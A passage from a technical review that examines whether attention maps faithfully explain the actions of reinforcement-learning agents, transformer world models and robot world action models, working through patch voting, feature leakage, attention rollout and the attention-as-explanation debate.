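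*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot with two arms. Its two cameras stay fixed, and the system warps their images to imitate two eyes turning towards a point. It processes the centre of each view in more detail than the edges. One module learns to find and follow a named object, and a second learns by reinforcement to choose that object. The second module's reward is higher when the arm policy better predicts the movements in human demonstrations, a scheme taken from *Eye, Robot* (2025). Over seven real-world tasks, the robot succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a robot with the same cameras and no gaze. For putting a straw into a lidded cup, the rates were 44 and 8 per cent.

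With distracting objects on the table, the robot reached for the right object when it was looking at that object, and mostly missed when it was looking elsewhere. This is better evidence than a bright spot over a ball in an attention map, because it links where the robot looked to whether it succeeded. However, Hari and colleagues didn't move the gaze themselves to see whether the arm followed, so the clutter might have misled the gaze and the arm separately.

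### Ten patches out of 529

Tang and colleagues took a different approach. Their agent processes the whole frame, ranks every part of it and keeps the top ten.

It first shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7 by 7 window across it in steps of 4 pixels. The window fits in 23 positions across and 23 down, which gives 529 overlapping patches. Each patch is a list of 147 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Two small learned layers turn every patch into a key and a query of four numbers each. The agent then compares every patch with every other:

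A = softmax((XWₖ)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147)

X holds the patches, one per row, and Wₖ and W_q are the learned layers. The result, A, is a 529 by 529 matrix whose rows each sum to one. It contains nearly 280,000 weights, but the two layers that produce it have only 1,184 parameters in total.

The agent then adds up each column of the matrix and ranks the patches by their totals. Tang and colleagues describe this as a vote. Each patch divides one vote among all the patches, including itself, and a patch's column total is the number of votes it receives. An ordinary transformer would instead use the weights to average the patches' value vectors, which this agent doesn't have.

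The agent selects the ten patches with the most votes, then discards their pixels and keeps only their positions. Its controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives the row and column of each patch's centre, or 20 numbers per frame. It uses these numbers and its memory to set the steering, accelerator and brake in CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. In DoomTakeCover, where monsters throw fireballs across a room, it chooses between moving left, moving right and standing still.

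The whole agent has 3,667 parameters. Tang and colleagues train it with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. In each round, CMA-ES draws 256 sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the agent with each set, and shifts the distribution towards the sets that did best. For CarRacing, the agent plays 16 games with each set, or 4,096 games per round.

The trained agent scored 914 ± 15 points (mean ± standard deviation over 100 games) in CarRacing, where 900 counts as solved, and 1,125 ± 589 in DoomTakeCover, where the threshold is 750. Tang and colleagues suggest that the Doom scores vary so much because a fireball outside the agent's view can hit it while it dodges another. An earlier agent with a world model and 4.7 million parameters scored 906 ± 21 and 1,092 ± 556. When *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* repeated the training with half as many rounds, candidates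 and games, the averages were 889 and 959.

### What the designers saw in the maps

A map for this agent is ten white squares drawn over the frame. In CarRacing, the squares lie mostly along the edge of the road and move to a bend before the car starts to turn. Most are on the left, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the car driving anticlockwise around a looped track. In DoomTakeCover, the squares lie on fireballs and monsters. When the player nears a corner, some move to the wall, and the player changes its dodging strategy instead of getting stuck. Some squares also lie on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait in the middle. Since the controller receives only positions, Tang and colleagues suspect that it uses the panel as a fixed reference point for estimating the distance to the fireballs.

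Tang and colleagues also collected the votes from 20 test games and plotted the top 5 per cent. The distributions looked similar across games. The patches with the most votes showed fire or the red and white markers at bends. Those near the 5 per cent cut-off showed road edges and wall texture, and those with almost no votes were nearly blank. They conclude that the agent has learned what to attend to as well as where.

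The samples support the claim that voting separates informative patches from plain ones. But 5 per cent of 529 is about 26 patches per frame, and the agent keeps ten, so most of the patches in the plotted range never reached the controller. A patch can evidently be informative without being selected.

### Unselected patches cast most of the votes

The claim by Tang and Ha that the agent uses only the selected patches is true of the controller but not of the agent as a whole, because every patch votes. Suppose a frame had only three patches, showing a bend marker, a road edge and some grass, and the agent kept one. If the marker patch's scores for the three are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax divides its vote into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With similar scores for the other two patches, the votes might be:

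| Vote cast by | For the marker | For the edge | For the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Edge | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Grass | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.58 | 1.15 | 0.27 |

The agent selects the marker. Suppose the grass changes colour, so that its scores become 1, 2 and 0 while the other two patches' votes stay the same. This is possible because a patch's key determines the votes it gives and its query determines the votes it receives, and a change in its pixels can alter the key without altering the query. The grass now gives 0.24 to the marker and 0.67 to the edge. The totals become 1.15 for the marker and 1.58 for the edge, so the agent selects the edge and the controller receives a different position. The grass gets 0.27 votes in both cases and never appears on the map.

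In the real agent, 519 of the 529 votes, or 98 per cent, come from patches the map leaves dark. These votes don't always affect the outcome. If a fireball attracts votes from almost every patch, changing one piece of wall will make no difference. Tang and colleagues don't report how close the vote totals of the tenth and eleventh patches usually are, so it is unclear how often the dark patches change which ones are selected.

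*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* describes a CarRacing agent that is probably influenced by regions it discards. The agent holds a vote among coloured regions and keeps only one, the smaller region of grass, which usually lies in the direction the car must turn. During training it also learned to separate the red corner markings from the track. The paper suggests that these markings help by voting for the grass next to them, but doesn't test this by removing them. If so, a map of the region the agent keeps would show only grass, even though the red markings helped select it.

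A patch that loses the vote also tells the controller something by its absence. If the ten winners are usually fireballs, the controller can infer that there is probably no fireball anywhere else. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this feature leakage, which occurs when a selection carries information about the features it leaves out. Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and the task is to predict their sum. The selector follows these rules:

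| First feature | Second feature | What the predictor receives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the first is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | the second is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | the second is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor never receives both features, but it can always give the right answer. For example, if it receives only the second feature and that feature is 0, the first must be 1, because otherwise it would have received nothing. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector leaks information unless the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values. Tang and colleagues' agent can't meet this condition because each selection depends on votes from the entire frame.

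Tang and Ha also replaced the grass around the track with random noise and trained new agents from scratch. The selected patches all lay on the noise, but an agent with ten patches still averaged 577 points. Tang and Ha suggest that it finds the lane from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen. Scores rose from 452 with five patches to 660 with 20, which fits this explanation because more patches allow a finer count. The road never appears on the map of selected patches, but it determines where the noise patches can be, so it would be wrong to conclude from the map that the agent ignores the road.

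### Positions without content

The selected patches have the opposite problem, since they appear on the map but the controller never receives their contents. If a fireball and a piece of wall swapped places and the agent still selected the same positions in the same order, the controller would produce the same action.

It can nevertheless drive well because the selector and the controller evolve together. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* describes the result as an implicit agreement. If the selector always picks the same kind of thing, the controller doesn't need information about what it is. If the selector picks several kinds, the controller can distinguish them only if each kind stays in its own part of the screen or always has the same rank among the ten. Hassler and colleagues report a similar dependence in image models. Models trained together with their own gaze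 policy did better than models trained on random glimpses, even when the randomly trained models received the learned sequence of glimpses at test time.

A shared code of this kind can also make an attention map misleading. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when a selector and a predictor train together, the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of features. Oosterhuis and colleagues recount an extreme example of theirs, in which a system selects one pixel from an image of a digit and still classifies digits as accurately as possible, because the pixel's position stands for the digit. Jacovi and Goldberg raised the same worry about selected words. DoomTakeCover has only three actions, so three distinguishable arrangements of patches would be enough to determine every action.

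An elaborate code would be difficult for Tang and colleagues' selector to produce, though. It has 1,184 parameters, no memory and no information about where a patch lies, so two patches with identical pixels receive identical votes wherever they are. It can't simply select the top left corner to signal "go left". The noise experiment suggests that it could easily produce a cruder signal, such as how many selected patches fall on each side.

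The fireballs in DoomTakeCover are a good test of how much one can infer from the selected positions. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* introduces a Doom agent that selects a single region. The agent ignores the fireballs because an early processing step removes them from the image. It attends to the rightmost monster and moves rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. This agent averaged 931 points and the retrained version of Tang and colleagues' agent averaged 959, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper therefore suggests that the earlier agent's controller may also rely on regular movement and ignore the fireballs' coordinates.

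The comparison shows that an agent can survive about as long without any information about fireballs. Good play and white squares on the fireballs are therefore not enough to conclude that the agent dodges them by sight. Agents with equal scores may still use different strategies, and a version that selects ten regions scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to fireballs.

There is also reason to doubt that the status panel serves as an anchor. The panel never moves, so the controller could learn its coordinates as constants without receiving them. The panel might appear on the map simply because the agent has to select ten patches even when there are few fireballs. In that case, the number of panel patches would roughly indicate to the controller how many fireballs there are.

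The anchor idea has more support in *EyeRobot 2.0*. While handling the marker, the robot sometimes looks at a pencil pouch that always lay roughly straight ahead in the demonstrations, and Hari and colleagues also describe the pouch as an anchor. Their robot measures its arm movements from the direction of its gaze, so where it looks affects how it calculates them. When they switched to fixed coordinates in simulation, success fell by 21 percentage points, to about the level of the robot without gaze. This confirms that the robot uses the direction of its gaze as a reference, regardless of what it sees there.

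### Earlier glimpses

Choosing glimpses one at a time can solve the leakage problem. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method that reveals features in rounds, uses only the features already revealed to choose the next one, and never hides a feature again. They prove that its selections leak nothing, because the selector can't access a feature's value before choosing it. Mnih and colleagues' agent works similarly on a still image. Its first glimpse is random, and it chooses each later one using its memory of earlier glimpses. If each glimpse is a single sharp crop, the agent's choice of location can't encode anything it hasn't yet seen.

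However, the proof covers everything revealed so far, and a map usually shows only the latest glimpse. Mnih and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show how much earlier glimpses matter. Their model saw only an 8 by 8 pixel crop of a 28 by 28 image at a time. With one random glimpse, it misclassified 42.85 per cent of the digits. The error fell to 6.27 per cent with two glimpses and 1.29 per cent with six, about the same as for a network that received the whole image. A complete map of the six-glimpse model would therefore have to show all six crops.

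Memory also mixes information from different moments in a game. Shang and Ryoo's agent can combine its last few views by position into one picture, parts of which are out of date. Shang and Ryoo trained agents with and without this memory, in both cases leaving out the extra reward for informative views. The agents averaged 0.421 with the memory and 0.231 without it, where 1 is the score of a standard agent that sees the full screen. Past views therefore help the agents play, but we can't tell from these averages which view led to a particular action.

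*CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the current glimpse explains very little. Its Atari agent chooses one of 25 screen positions to look at in each step and acts on the last four patches it has seen. In one sequence from Asterix, the player's character is in the top left corner while the agent keeps looking at an empty area at the middle right. The agent may be acting on an earlier view of the character, or it may have lost track of it. The agent's average score of 495, not far below the 620 of non-expert humans, doesn't show which is true for any single move.

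Adding up where the agent looked over a whole game into one map doesn't help much either, because the map leaves out the order of the looks. Lorenz and colleagues found that their agent's maps resembled those of human players early in a game, even though the agent looked around the screen in a different order. They warn that such maps can hide completely different ways of sampling the screen.

The arm policy in *EyeRobot 2.0* avoids most of this problem because it has no memory of earlier images. Each new prediction uses visual information only from the current view, including its blurred edges. But the policy predicts 1.5 seconds of movement at a time, and the robot blends overlapping predictions, so part of a movement may still come from a view more than a second old.

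## What do transformer world models attend to, and how does that reach the agent's action?

An LSTM compresses everything an agent has seen into one set of numbers, so it is hard to tell which earlier view led to a particular action. A transformer world model keeps past inputs as separate tokens, each with its own attention weight that can be inspected. But the transformer is trained to predict the game, and in several well-known agents a separate network picks the actions without receiving anything from it, so the attention weights may not show what the agent used to choose an action.

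### Sixteen tokens per frame

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) describes IRIS, an Atari agent whose policy learns entirely inside its world model. Training repeats three steps: the agent plays the real game and stores what happened, the world model learns from the stored games, and the policy practises on sequences the world model generates.

The first part of the world model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame and redraws it from the compressed version. It turns a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, into 16 vectors and replaces each with the closest match from a learned list of 512. The match's entry number in the list is called a token. Since 512 is 2⁹, each token holds at most 9 bits, and the 16 tokens for a frame hold at most 144.

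The second part is a transformer. Its input is the 16 tokens of one frame, then a token for the action the agent took, then the next frame's tokens, and so on for up to 20 steps, or 340 tokens. It predicts the next frame one token at a time, estimating

P(token k of frame t + 1 | frames 0 to t, actions 0 to t, tokens 1 to k − 1 of frame t + 1)

It also predicts the reward and whether the game ends. The stored games supply the right answers, so nobody has to label anything.

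Practice starts from a stored frame. The policy picks an action, the transformer predicts the reward and the next 16 tokens, and the autoencoder decodes those tokens into a new frame for the policy. After 20 such steps, a reinforcement-learning rule makes the actions that led to high predicted rewards more likely. In imagined games of Breakout, broken bricks disappear and earn points, and missing the ball ends the game. After about two hours of real play per game, IRIS averaged 83.7 points on Breakout, against 30.5 for a human, and beat the human score on 10 of 26 games.

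The policy is a separate network made of convolutional layers and an LSTM. In the real game, the autoencoder compresses and redraws each frame, the policy picks an action from the redrawn frame and its own memory, and the transformer doesn't run. Micheli and colleagues mention that the policy could use the world model's internal states, but only as an idea for future work.

The policy can't use anything that the autoencoder loses. In Alien, the reconstructed frames often lacked the player's character. With 64 tokens per frame, the character reappeared and the average score rose from 420 to 570. The same change raised the score on Asterix from 854 to 1,890. The tokens are thus a bottleneck, but a map of the transformer's attention wouldn't show what they have lost. The autoencoder's attention layers also mix information across the frame, so overlaying the map on the screen would be as unreliable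 as it was for the Action Q-Transformer.

### One token for the whole screen

Robine, Höftmann and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions*, use far fewer tokens. Their encoder compresses the last four frames into 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. These variables hold at most 160 bits, about as much as a frame in IRIS, but they enter the transformer as a single token. Each time step adds a state token, an action token and a reward token. The transformer's context covers 16 steps, which is 47 tokens rather than 48 because the latest reward is not yet available.

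Attention compares every token with every other, so its computational load grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence of 340 tokens needs about 52 times as many comparisons as one of 47. *DreamFormer* (2026), which presents a world model for robots, names this load as the drawback of IRIS. But in the shorter sequence, a state token covers the whole screen, so the attention weights can show which moment a prediction draws on but not which object.

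The transformer's output at the latest action token is the hidden state h. Small networks use h to predict the next state code z, the reward and whether the game continues. The policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps and takes the predicted z directly as input, so the frames don't have to be reconstructed. In the real game, the encoder computes z from the last four frames and the policy acts on z alone.

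Robine and colleagues also tried a policy that reads both z and h. It sometimes did better during training, but its final scores were equal or lower. They suspect the policy couldn't keep up with the changes in h as the transformer learned. Leaving out h also makes the agent about three times as fast, at 653 frames per second instead of 213.

### Maps over past frames

Micheli and colleagues published no attention maps for IRIS, but Zhang (2026) later found in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* that some of IRIS's attention heads attend more to particular parts of the screen. Robine and colleagues published maps made with a method called attention rollout.

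Rollout combines the layers of a transformer by multiplying their attention weights. If the output gives token B a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and B's position gives token C a weight of 0.8 in the first, then C receives a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by that route. Rollout adds up the weights from all such routes. It ignores the values that the attention weights multiply, so it estimates only where information could have come from.

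Robine and colleagues' main example is an imagined sequence from Assault, a shooting game. The world model places much of its attention weight on the current action and the last three states. It places some on older states and rewards, especially two large rewards, and very little on past actions. Robine and colleagues take this as confirmation that the world model uses the rewards, and suggest that the rewards mark events that help with prediction.

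The pattern makes sense because the next frame depends on the button just pressed, while the effects of earlier buttons already show in later states. But this is one moment in one game, and part of the brightness on the current action may come from the method. The hidden state h is at the current action's position, and rollout counts the residual connection, which carries each position's content past the attention step, as attention from that position to itself.

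Retraining provides better evidence about the rewards. When Robine and colleagues retrained the model without reward tokens on three games, scores fell in some and stayed about the same in others. The rewards can evidently help the world model, but this doesn't show that the two bright ones changed the prediction in Assault. Cutting the history from 16 steps to four also lowered scores, so older tokens seem to matter.

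The transformer's attention weights vary between games and from moment to moment. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, a car that hits the player pushes them back even if they keep pressing up. At one such moment, the transformer gave past states and rewards more weight than average. Robine and colleagues conclude that the world model has learned to handle this situation separately. One could test this directly by blocking attention to those earlier tokens and checking whether the imagined player then walks through the car.

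*Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar model for teams of agents in StarCraft II battles. Each agent turns its own observation into 16 tokens, and a shared transformer predicts what that agent will observe next. An extra attention module gives each agent a summary of what the whole team observes and does.

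In a battle of three units against five, one attention head attended mainly to the last step. Another showed regular stripes because it attended to the same token position in several earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues take the first pattern to mean that the world model has learned the Markov property, meaning that the current state is enough to predict the next. The striped head is evidence against this interpretation. Both maps are examples from a transformer with 40 heads.

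The module that summarises the team also showed two attention patterns. Agents attended to different tokens in one head and to much the same tokens in another. Training without the module made little difference with three agents but lowered win rates in larger teams, so the summary helps prediction in those teams. As in IRIS, the policy is separate from the world model. This small network usually reads the agent's last five reconstructed observations.

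### What a map of predictions can explain

Deleting the transformer from any of these three agents after training would not change how the policy behaves, so the transformer's attention explains its predictions, not the agent's actions. In the Assault example, the policy had already chosen the action that the attention map highlights, and the transformer used that action to predict what would happen next.

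The transformer still influences the policy through training. If imagined cars in Freeway passed harmlessly through the player, the policy would never learn to avoid them. Micheli and colleagues describe a real case in Frostbite. Leaving the first level takes a long and unlikely sequence of actions, so the stored games contain too little of the next level for the world model to simulate it. As a result, the policy gets no practice there.

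In Robine and colleagues' agent, the transformer also influences the policy through the encoder. The policy reads the encoder's state codes, and training pulls these codes towards the transformer's predictions. A map of the transformer's attention might therefore help explain how a policy acquired a bad habit, even though it can't show what the policy used in a given frame.

### Attention over past objects

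A world model can also use one token per object, as *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) does for simulated robot arms. Its encoder describes each frame with a fixed number of vectors called slots. Ordinary attention divides a query's weight among locations, whereas slot attention first divides each location among the slots. With two slots that score 2 and 0 at a location, the first gets 0.88 of it and the second 0.12. After training, most slots hold one object each, and three cover different parts of the robot.

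A transformer predicts how the slots will change, and the policy is trained on these predictions. The policy has its own transformer, which processes the slots from every frame so far. Mosbach and colleagues use attention rollout to map this second transformer's attention, and they shade each object according to its slot's weight. Their map therefore describes the network that picks the action, unlike the maps from Assault and StarCraft.

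In one example, the robot has to push a block to a spot marked by a red sphere. The policy puts most of its attention weight on the robot and a green cube, and very little on the distracting objects. The sphere has been out of sight for 15 steps, but the policy attends to its slot from the last frame in which it was visible. The policy's attention scores include a penalty that grows with a token's age, so the old slot must have scored high enough to overcome it. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the policy discovers the relevant objects by itself, even over long periods.

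However, the encoder computes each slot partly from its previous version, so the current slots may already contain the sphere's position. One could test whether the policy needs the old slot by hiding it and checking whether the robot still pushes the block to the right place. The slots as a whole clearly help. On tasks where the robot must find the odd one out among several objects, the agent succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6.9 per cent for a version without slots, but this comparison can't confirm the map for any one action.

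### Policies that read the transformer

Many newer world models keep the overall design of IRIS. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still trains its policy on imagined 15-step sequences. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) predicts all of a frame's tokens at once instead of one by one. In other recent agents, the policy does take input directly from the transformer.

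*DashVMC* (2026) describes an agent for Geometry Dash, a game of jumping over obstacles. Its transformer receives the last four frames, at 64 image tokens each, along with action tokens and tokens that mark whether the player is alive. In both practice and live play, the policy takes as input the transformer's output at the latest action token. Live play skips only the step of generating the next frame.

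A map of this transformer's attention gives indirect evidence of what influences the agent's action. The transformer stays frozen while the policy learns, so its attention reflects what helps predict the next frame, and the policy may use only part of the transformer's output. If the transformer attends to a moving background to predict it, the background will be bright on the map even if the policy ignores it.

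*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) adds agent tokens to the transformer alongside the image and action tokens. A small network turns the output at an agent token into an action. The policy first learns by imitating recorded behaviour, then improves by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences.

*SplatWAM* (2026) also uses agent tokens and lets them attend to the world model's tokens, but not the other way round. This gives two separate kinds of attention map. The agent tokens' weights show which world tokens the policy uses, and the weights among the world tokens show how the model built up the information in them. Each kind covers only part of the path from image to action.

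| Design | What the policy reads when it acts | Does the predicting transformer run? |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS (Micheli and colleagues) | Redrawn current frame, plus its own memory | No |
| Robine and colleagues | Code for the last four frames | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Usually the last five redrawn observations | No |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Object slots from all frames so far, through its own transformer | No |
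| *DashVMC* | The transformer's hidden state | Yes |
| *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* | Agent tokens inside the transformer | Yes |

### World action models

World action models for robots connect prediction and action even more closely, because the part that produces actions attends directly to the hidden states of a video-predicting model. *Phoenix* (2026) shows the basic design. Two transformers run side by side, one for video and one for actions. Both start from random noise and gradually remove it, the first to predict the coming frames and the second to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. At every layer, the action tokens attend to one another and to all the visual tokens, including those of the predicted frames, but the visual tokens can't attend to the action tokens.

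The action tokens' attention weights give a map over the current and predicted images, but these tokens also attend to other inputs, which in Phoenix include the written instruction and the robot's own state. A robot might close its gripper mainly because its arm has reached a certain position, and the map would still highlight some part of the image even though the image had little influence on the action.

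*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) makes part of this measurable because its action tokens attend to the video model's hidden states, to tokens that describe the scene's geometry, and to one another under a single softmax. If the video tokens received 0.6 of the weight, the geometry tokens 0.3 and the action tokens 0.1, one could compare these shares directly. With a separate softmax for each source, every source would receive a total weight of 1, however little useful information it contained.

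In *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026), visual information reaches the action in two stages. A set of learned queries gathers information from one hidden layer of a visual encoder, and the action decoder then uses the result. Tracing an action back to the image would require combining the attention weights from both stages.

Attention can also run from video to actions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares ways of making a predicted video follow the robot's commands. In one, modelled on a system called Motus, only the video tokens have queries, so the attention maps show only where the predicted video reads from. Another system, DreamZero, gives the action tokens queries of their own.

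In models with action queries, the queries' attention maps can be quite regular. *Sparse-WAM* (2026) reports that each predicted frame receives most of its attention from the actions planned for about the same time. With 16 actions and four frames, the first four actions would attend mainly to the first frame. The regions that receive the most attention also move from one predicted frame to the next. *Sparse-WAM* keeps only some regions to save computation, so it selects them separately for each frame.

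Training a model on actions seems to affect what it attends to. *LeanWAM* (2026) compares two versions of a module that reads the current frame and four future ones. The version trained with actions attended mostly to the gripper and the object it was moving, such as a bowl or a ketchup bottle, while the version trained without them spread its attention over the robot's arm and objects irrelevant to the task. The published comparison covers two tasks.

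*World Tokens* (2026) uses world modelling as a training aid and measures how concentrated attention is. In a task that involved putting two groceries in a basket, the patch with the most attention in the main camera view received 0.42 of the weight, compared with 0.10 without the world-model training. A concentrated map is easier to read, but it still shows only how attention weight is distributed.

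Many of these robot policies learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They are trained to match the movements of people demonstrating a task. Anything that helps predict the demonstrator's next movement is therefore useful to the policy, even if it doesn't affect whether the task succeeds. As a result, a map may highlight an object that always lay in the same place during the demonstrations, like the pencil pouch that Hari and colleagues' robot sometimes looked at.

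### WorldGuide's map

*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an attention map as an explanation of a robot's decisions. WorldGuide trains a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The world model's attention affects what the policy learns, but WorldGuide discards the world model after training, so it isn't a world action model.

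The world model first learns to predict the results of both successful and failed attempts. A second stage trains it to tell apart successes and failures that look alike. It then stays frozen while the policy learns from demonstrations and from an additional reward:

reward = −(sum over future frames of α × distance)

Here, distance measures how far the predicted frame's features are from those of a successful demonstration. The weights α come from the world model's attention, averaged over layers, heads and queries and then passed through a softmax. Suppose two future frames have distances of 1 and 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the reward is −1.4, and with the weights swapped it is −2.6. The world model's attention helps determine which mistakes count most in training, but the robot does not use the world model when it acts.

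Liu and colleagues instead publish a map of the policy's attention from its action tokens to image patches. In each of several scenes, the bright area lies on the object the robot is handling. They conclude that attention "dynamically grounds decision-making on task-relevant contact regions" rather than on the background.

This map at least comes from the network that acts. But it colours only the top 3 to 10 per cent of the attention weight, so 90 per cent or more may lie on patches it leaves blank, some of them in the background. The policy's image encoder also mixes information between patches.

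Liu and colleagues present the map when discussing how the world model reshapes the policy's representation. Their full training method raised average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 96.5 to 98.4 per cent. Attributing the bright spots to the world model as well would require evidence that they are weaker or in different places in the policy trained without it.

Comparing attention maps from successful and failed trials would also help. On real-robot tasks that left little room for error, the WorldGuide policy succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, and two other policies succeeded in 7 of 60 each. If the map were just as bright over the object in WorldGuide's 49 failures, attention to the object would not explain its 11 successes.

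## Can an attention map look right and still mislead?

In Breakout, an attention map can give a plausible explanation of the paddle's next move by highlighting the ball, even when the move depends on something the map leaves dark. Patch voting can cause this in a hard-attention agent, and it can happen in several other ways with soft attention and transformers.

### Information can spread before the attention step

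In the agent built by Mott and colleagues, neighbouring grid locations draw on overlapping parts of the screen, so a weight on the ball's location may partly reflect a nearby brick. Over time, the convolutional LSTM can carry information much further. Its 3 by 3 kernels compute each location's new state from the old states of that location and its eight neighbours, which lets information move one cell per step in any direction, including diagonally. On the 27 by 20 grid, information from any cell could in principle reach any other within 26 steps. Because the agent receives only every fourth frame, 26 steps take about 1.7 seconds of play at the usual 60 frames per second.

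This possibility follows from the design but has not been measured. Training may well keep information close to the object it describes, because the agent attaches a position code to each location, and the code is useful only if the information stored there describes what is at that location.

Mott and colleagues compared their attention maps with blur-based saliency maps and found that they corresponded well. However, they let the agent play more than 200 normal frames and blurred only the last one, so the effect of the blur had no time to spread across the grid. The test would miss information that had left its original location several steps earlier. One could find this information by blurring an object in a single frame and tracking how the features at distant locations change over the next 26 steps.

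### Inputs that bypass attention

The queries, the previous action and the previous reward also enter this agent's main memory, and none of them appears on a map.

In Breakout, a reward means that the ball has just hit a brick and is probably on its way down. An agent could start moving its paddle because of the reward while its map happened to be bright over the ball. The previous action could also help it continue a routine, such as moving back and forth, whatever is on the screen. The bottleneck restricts only visual information, so it doesn't limit these inputs, and even a complete map of the visual input can't fully explain the action. One could measure the reward's influence by giving the agent a false reward with the same frames and checking whether it acts differently.

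The memory also bypasses the current map, as it does in agents that choose glimpses. An observer could look through the earlier maps, but the current one doesn't show which of them matters.

### Small weights on large values

A dark location can contribute more than a bright one if its value is larger, like the score counter in the three-location example. Suppose the ball has a weight of 0.9 and a brick has a weight of 0.1, and their values are single numbers, 0.1 and 5:

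ball: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

brick: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The brick has a ninth of the ball's weight but contributes more than five times as much.

To check whether their agent relies on faint parts of its maps, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero and rescaled the rest. Scores on Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders did not fall, so the agent probably does not need the very faint weights to play well. But the brick's weight of 0.1 is 11 per cent of the ball's, so this test would not have removed it.

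The problem affects the contents of a location more than its position. If the sine and cosine waves in the agent's position codes share the same frequencies, every code has the same length, so the weights correctly show how much each location's position contributes to the answer. The weights can mislead about the contents, because the 120 numbers that describe what is at a location can be close to zero in one place and large in another.

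Multiplying each attention weight by the size of its value would give a better map, but it still wouldn't show which inputs caused the output. Two contributions with opposite signs can cancel, and later layers may not use all the numbers they receive.

### Stacked layers and tokens that hold the whole image

Transformers such as the Action Q-Transformer also mix information between locations, so an attention weight on the ball's token in a later layer may pass on information about the paddle.

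Some tokens are designed to combine information from other tokens. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an Atari agent that splits each frame into patches and adds a class token, which belongs to no part of the image and gathers information from all the patches. A second transformer then receives only the class tokens of the last four frames and produces the action. Its attention weights can show which frame it draws on, but not which part of that frame, because each frame has been reduced to a single token.

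Mao and colleagues also plot the attention weights from the class token to the patches for Pong. The weights are high at the top of the screen, where the score is, low in the middle, and high at the bottom, where the paddles and ball are in their example. The researchers conclude that the agent captures the important spatial information. But in any layer after the first, a patch at the bottom may also hold information from the middle.

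Researchers have found that large vision transformers also use some patches of plain background to store information about the whole image. Adding a few spare tokens, called registers, gives the model another place to store it. If an agent used background patches this way, its attention map might be bright over an empty patch of sky because of information stored there, which could have come from anywhere on the screen.

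Attention rollout accounts for some of the mixing of information between tokens across layers, but like a single attention map, it understates a token's influence when a small attention weight multiplies a large value vector.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that a model could make the same predictions with attention weights very different from those it had learned. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. Removing words with high weights often had little effect, and removing words with low weights sometimes had a large one.

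Jain and Wallace's result is a weaker objection to attention maps than it may seem, because the model did use its original weights, even if other weights would have given the same output. For example, if two locations both have a value of 3, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 3, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Serrano and Smith's result is a stronger objection, because an explanation should let us predict what would happen if part of the input were missing.

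According to Kadem and Zheng, the main contribution of Wiegreffe and Pinter's (2019) reply to the critics was to separate plausible explanations from faithful ones. A map bright over the ball is plausible whether or not the agent uses the ball. A map bright over the status panel in DoomTakeCover looks odd, but it could be faithful if the panel affects what the agent does. Attention weights may therefore be informative in a particular model, but a sensible-looking map is not evidence that they are.

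Kadem and Zheng list three requirements for a faithful explanation, which they attribute to Jacovi and Goldberg. Removing what the explanation marks as important should change the output substantially, removing the rest should change it little, and models that work in equivalent ways should receive the same explanation. The first two requirements assume that each part matters independently of the others. If an agent can get the ball's position from either the screen or its memory, removing only one of them may not change the output, even though the agent needs the ball's position.

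More recent studies have looked at particular models to find out when attention weights are informative and about what.

### Prediction without causation

An attention pattern can reveal which rule a model follows even if the pattern doesn't help the model follow it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, one accepting any string with as many closing as opening brackets and the other accepting only strings with properly nested brackets. They then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one that was never opened. A model that counts brackets would accept this string, while one that checks nesting would reject it.

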